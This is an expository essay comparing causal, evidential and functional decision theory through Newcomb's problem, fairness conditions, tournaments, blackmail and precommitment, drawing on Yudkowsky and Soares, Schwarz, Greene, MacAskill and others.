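Using actual payoffs does not avoid this difficulty. An agent could play Newcomb's problem many times and settle on the act that had paid best on average, but Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that this way of learning leads to EDT. The proof is trivial because the agent's average payoff in rounds where she took one box estimates her expected payoff given that she takes one box, and EDT ranks acts by these conditional expected payoffs.

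A causal theorist would want a different set of rounds, in which the agent chooses by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever way the coin lands, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more on average. The averages from both sets of rounds are objective facts about what people won, but the theorists disagree about which should guide the agent when she isn't tossing a coin.

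*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better, and compares the debate to arguing about the best programming language. In another forum essay, Jesse Clifton and a co-author say that "winning" gives very little guidance on which norms of rationality to follow.

The lack of a common score doesn't by itself support the stronger conclusion, because philosophers also defend decision theories without counting winnings. Schwarz mentions representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Someone could reject CDT because she rejects one of those constraints, regardless of how much CDT's followers win.

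### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that one can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. For example, "alphabetical decision theory" tells an agent to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The theory usually works badly, but its followers would get rich if a reliable predictor paid them and punished everyone else. Similarly, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to people who follow EDT, or to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. No theory can do best in all such cases.

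Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why an agent takes one box. It would be unfair if the predictor scanned an agent's brain and punished her for following CDT.

Greene similarly requires that the rules for rewards and punishments not essentially refer to the agent's theory. Greene compares breaking this requirement to a flu trial in which someone poisons all the patients who get the real treatment and nobody else. Patients on the placebo would do better, but this wouldn't show that the treatment was ineffective. On Greene's view, causal theorists shouldn't say that Newcomb's predictor rewards people *for* irrationality, because the reward depends only on a predicted act.

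In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says the claim that FDT agents get more utility is unhelpfully vague, and implausible when made precise. He also thinks that saying FDT does best in fair problems is a weak argument if one cannot define that class of problems or explain why it is interesting.

Demski agreed that the FDT paper should have included a definition, and suggested one-player game trees. The payoffs in such a tree depend on chance and on what the player does at each point. The tree can't record which theory the player follows, so it can't represent an unfair problem.

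This makes fairness precise, at least for problems that fit into a tree. But excluding unfair problems doesn't settle whether to score a strategy from the start of the tree, as Demski does, or from the player's current decision point.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a harder case themselves. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet an FDT agent will always lose, while CDT and EDT agents might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should instead see how a CDT agent does when the copy is of a *CDT* agent. They don't know how to convert problems this way in general.

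In the twin prisoner's dilemma, whether FDT or CDT scores higher depends on whether "the same problem" means the same relationship to the opponent or the same opponent. If each agent plays against its own twin, the FDT agent gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000. Suppose instead that both play against a copy of the FDT agent that always believes it is playing its twin. The copy cooperates each time, so the FDT agent still gets $1,000,000, but the CDT agent defects and gets $1,001,000.

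Schwarz's example Procreation has this feature too. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his position has no children and has a much better life.

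Let a good life be worth 10, a miserable one 2, and not existing 0. If both men had fathers who followed FDT, the CDT agent gets 10 and the FDT agent gets 2. If each father shared his son's theory, the CDT agent's father had no children, so the CDT agent gets 0. A defender of FDT might say that the first comparison is unfair because the CDT agent benefits from his father's theory. But to correct this, the judge has to give the two men different fathers, so they no longer face exactly the same problem.

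### Tournaments

Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other. A reader on LessWrong suggested a similar test of decision theories, with agents who keep meeting predictors, police officers and people who might rescue them from the desert. Another reader replied that the result would depend on how often each situation came up.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 and doesn't affect the agent's health. An agent who follows plain EDT refuses to smoke, so she gets $1,000 less than a CDT agent with the same lesion status. In Newcomb's problem, she gets $979,000 more on average than a CDT agent. In a tournament with only these two problems, EDT agents earn more on average than CDT agents if more than one encounter in 980 is a Newcomb problem, and less if fewer are.

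FDT agents take one box and smoke, so they do at least as well as either group in any mixture of the two problems. The organiser could still make them lose by adding enough cases like Procreation, or enough people who punish followers of FDT. Schwarz points out that an engineer who expected such punishment would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Restricting the tournament to fair problems would remove the punishers, but it wouldn't determine how common the remaining problems should be.

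The results could also reflect the agents' desires rather than their decision theory. In Schwarz's prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. Suppose instead that she cares about both sentences equally. If her clone stays silent, staying silent makes their total two years instead of ten. If her clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Staying silent is never worse for her and sometimes better, so CDT agents who care about each other can do as well as FDT agents here.

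Schwarz would build this kind of agent for a world like ours. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises. So if evolution or a tournament favours cooperators, we can't tell from their success whether they have a different decision theory or kinder preferences.

A tournament also assigns theories to agents before the predictors examine them, as Greene's third experiment does, so a causal theorist can reject it as a test of acts for the same reason.

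### Would an agent want to be bound?

Kosoy proposes testing a decision theory by asking whether an agent who follows it would want to commit herself in advance, which judges each theory by its own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that CDT and EDT seem to fail. A blackmailer has written a program that, once running, will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor and runs the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

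Once the program is running, CDT and EDT agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and targets them. Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, either agent would pay, say, $500 for a device that forced it to refuse. An FDT agent refuses without the device, so the blackmailer leaves it alone.

The blackmailer may sometimes wrongly expect an agent to pay. If the error rate is 0.09%, an agent who would refuse loses $900 on average, while one who would pay always loses $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even if the agent already has the letter and knows that the prediction was wrong. If the error rate is above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying.

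CDT agents want to make only some commitments. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent would eagerly bind herself, before the predictor made a forecast, to take one box, but would refuse to bind herself not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Committing to take one box would help cause the million to be in the box, while committing not to smoke would do nothing for her health.

The timing of the offer also matters, and it affects CDT and EDT differently. Suppose both boxes are transparent, the predictor is 99% accurate, and someone offers to bind the agent to take one box:

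| When she gets the offer | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Accepts | Accepts | Would take one box anyway |
| After the prediction, before she looks | Refuses | Accepts | Would take one box anyway |
| After she sees the million | Refuses | Refuses | Would take one box anyway |

After the prediction, a CDT agent can't put money in the box by committing to one-box, so she expects only to lose $1,000 by doing so. For an EDT agent who hasn't looked in the box, committing would be evidence that it contains the million. Once she has seen the million, committing gives her no further evidence about what is in it.

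Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT is "reflectively stable" in fair problems, meaning that its followers wouldn't want to replace it. But an FDT agent reaches this conclusion using FDT's own counterfactuals. After receiving the blackmail letter, she reasons that if she were the sort of agent to switch to CDT and pay, she would get blackmailed more often. A CDT agent with the same letter reasons that refusing would cost her an extra $999,000, so at that moment each agent approves of her own theory.

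It is also easy to design a bad theory that passes. A theory could forbid its followers to adopt another one and require them to make all their other choices alphabetically. They would never want to replace it, however badly they did.

Nor would a CDT agent necessarily choose FDT as a replacement, since she gains nothing by one-boxing when the forecast came before she switched. Greene discusses several theories that try to extend the benefits of commitment further:

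- David Gauthier recommends carrying out a plan if it maximised expected utility to follow it at some earlier time. The proposal doesn't specify the time, and the answer in Newcomb's problem depends on whether it falls before or after the prediction.
- Edward McClennen recommends keeping resolutions that the agent has actually made. This doesn't help someone who first hears about the predictor when she is standing in front of the boxes.
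- Christopher Meacham recommends the strategy the agent would have bound herself to, given the credences she had before any evidence.

On a causal reading of Meacham's theory, the agent needs the probability she would have assigned, before considering any evidence, to the prediction still being in the future. If the predictor is almost perfect, one-boxing is the better strategy only if this probability is above about 0.1%. Greene finds it hard to see how the agent could assign such a probability. FDT may avoid the question because it uses logical dependence instead of time and causation.

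### The best theory to adopt

Causal theorists distinguish the question of which agent is best to build from the question of which act is right, so they can accept these results about commitment. In a blog post on committing in advance, Schwarz adds that an agent who binds herself to one-boxing effectively turns her future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision. The benefits of binding herself therefore don't show what she should choose if she is still free to decide.

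Beliefs can also be worth having for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct. If a billionaire paid people $1,000,000 to believe that seven is even, the belief would be profitable but still false. Similarly, a causal theorist can say that FDT might be profitable to adopt and still give bad advice.

The comparison is imperfect because arithmetic has a standard of truth that doesn't depend on what anybody earns. Causal theorists and success-first theorists disagree in part about whether rational choice has a standard beyond how well people do by following it. The cases also differ in that Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted act, while the billionaire pays for a belief.

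Self-endorsement is the most neutral of these tests because it doesn't judge a theory by a rival's measure. This makes its results against CDT and EDT interesting. Followers of either theory would sometimes pay to avoid making the choices their theory will later recommend, and they can work this out in advance. But a causal theorist can consistently accept this, and passing the test proves little, since the alphabetical rule can pass it too.

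Actual payoffs are a neutral record of what happened, and they can count against a theory when every reasonable comparison gives the same result. All three of Greene's experiments would count against a student who skips studying because she will either pass or fail anyway. In Newcomb's problem the experiments give different results, so theorists have to decide which comparison matters before the payoffs can count in favour of either side.
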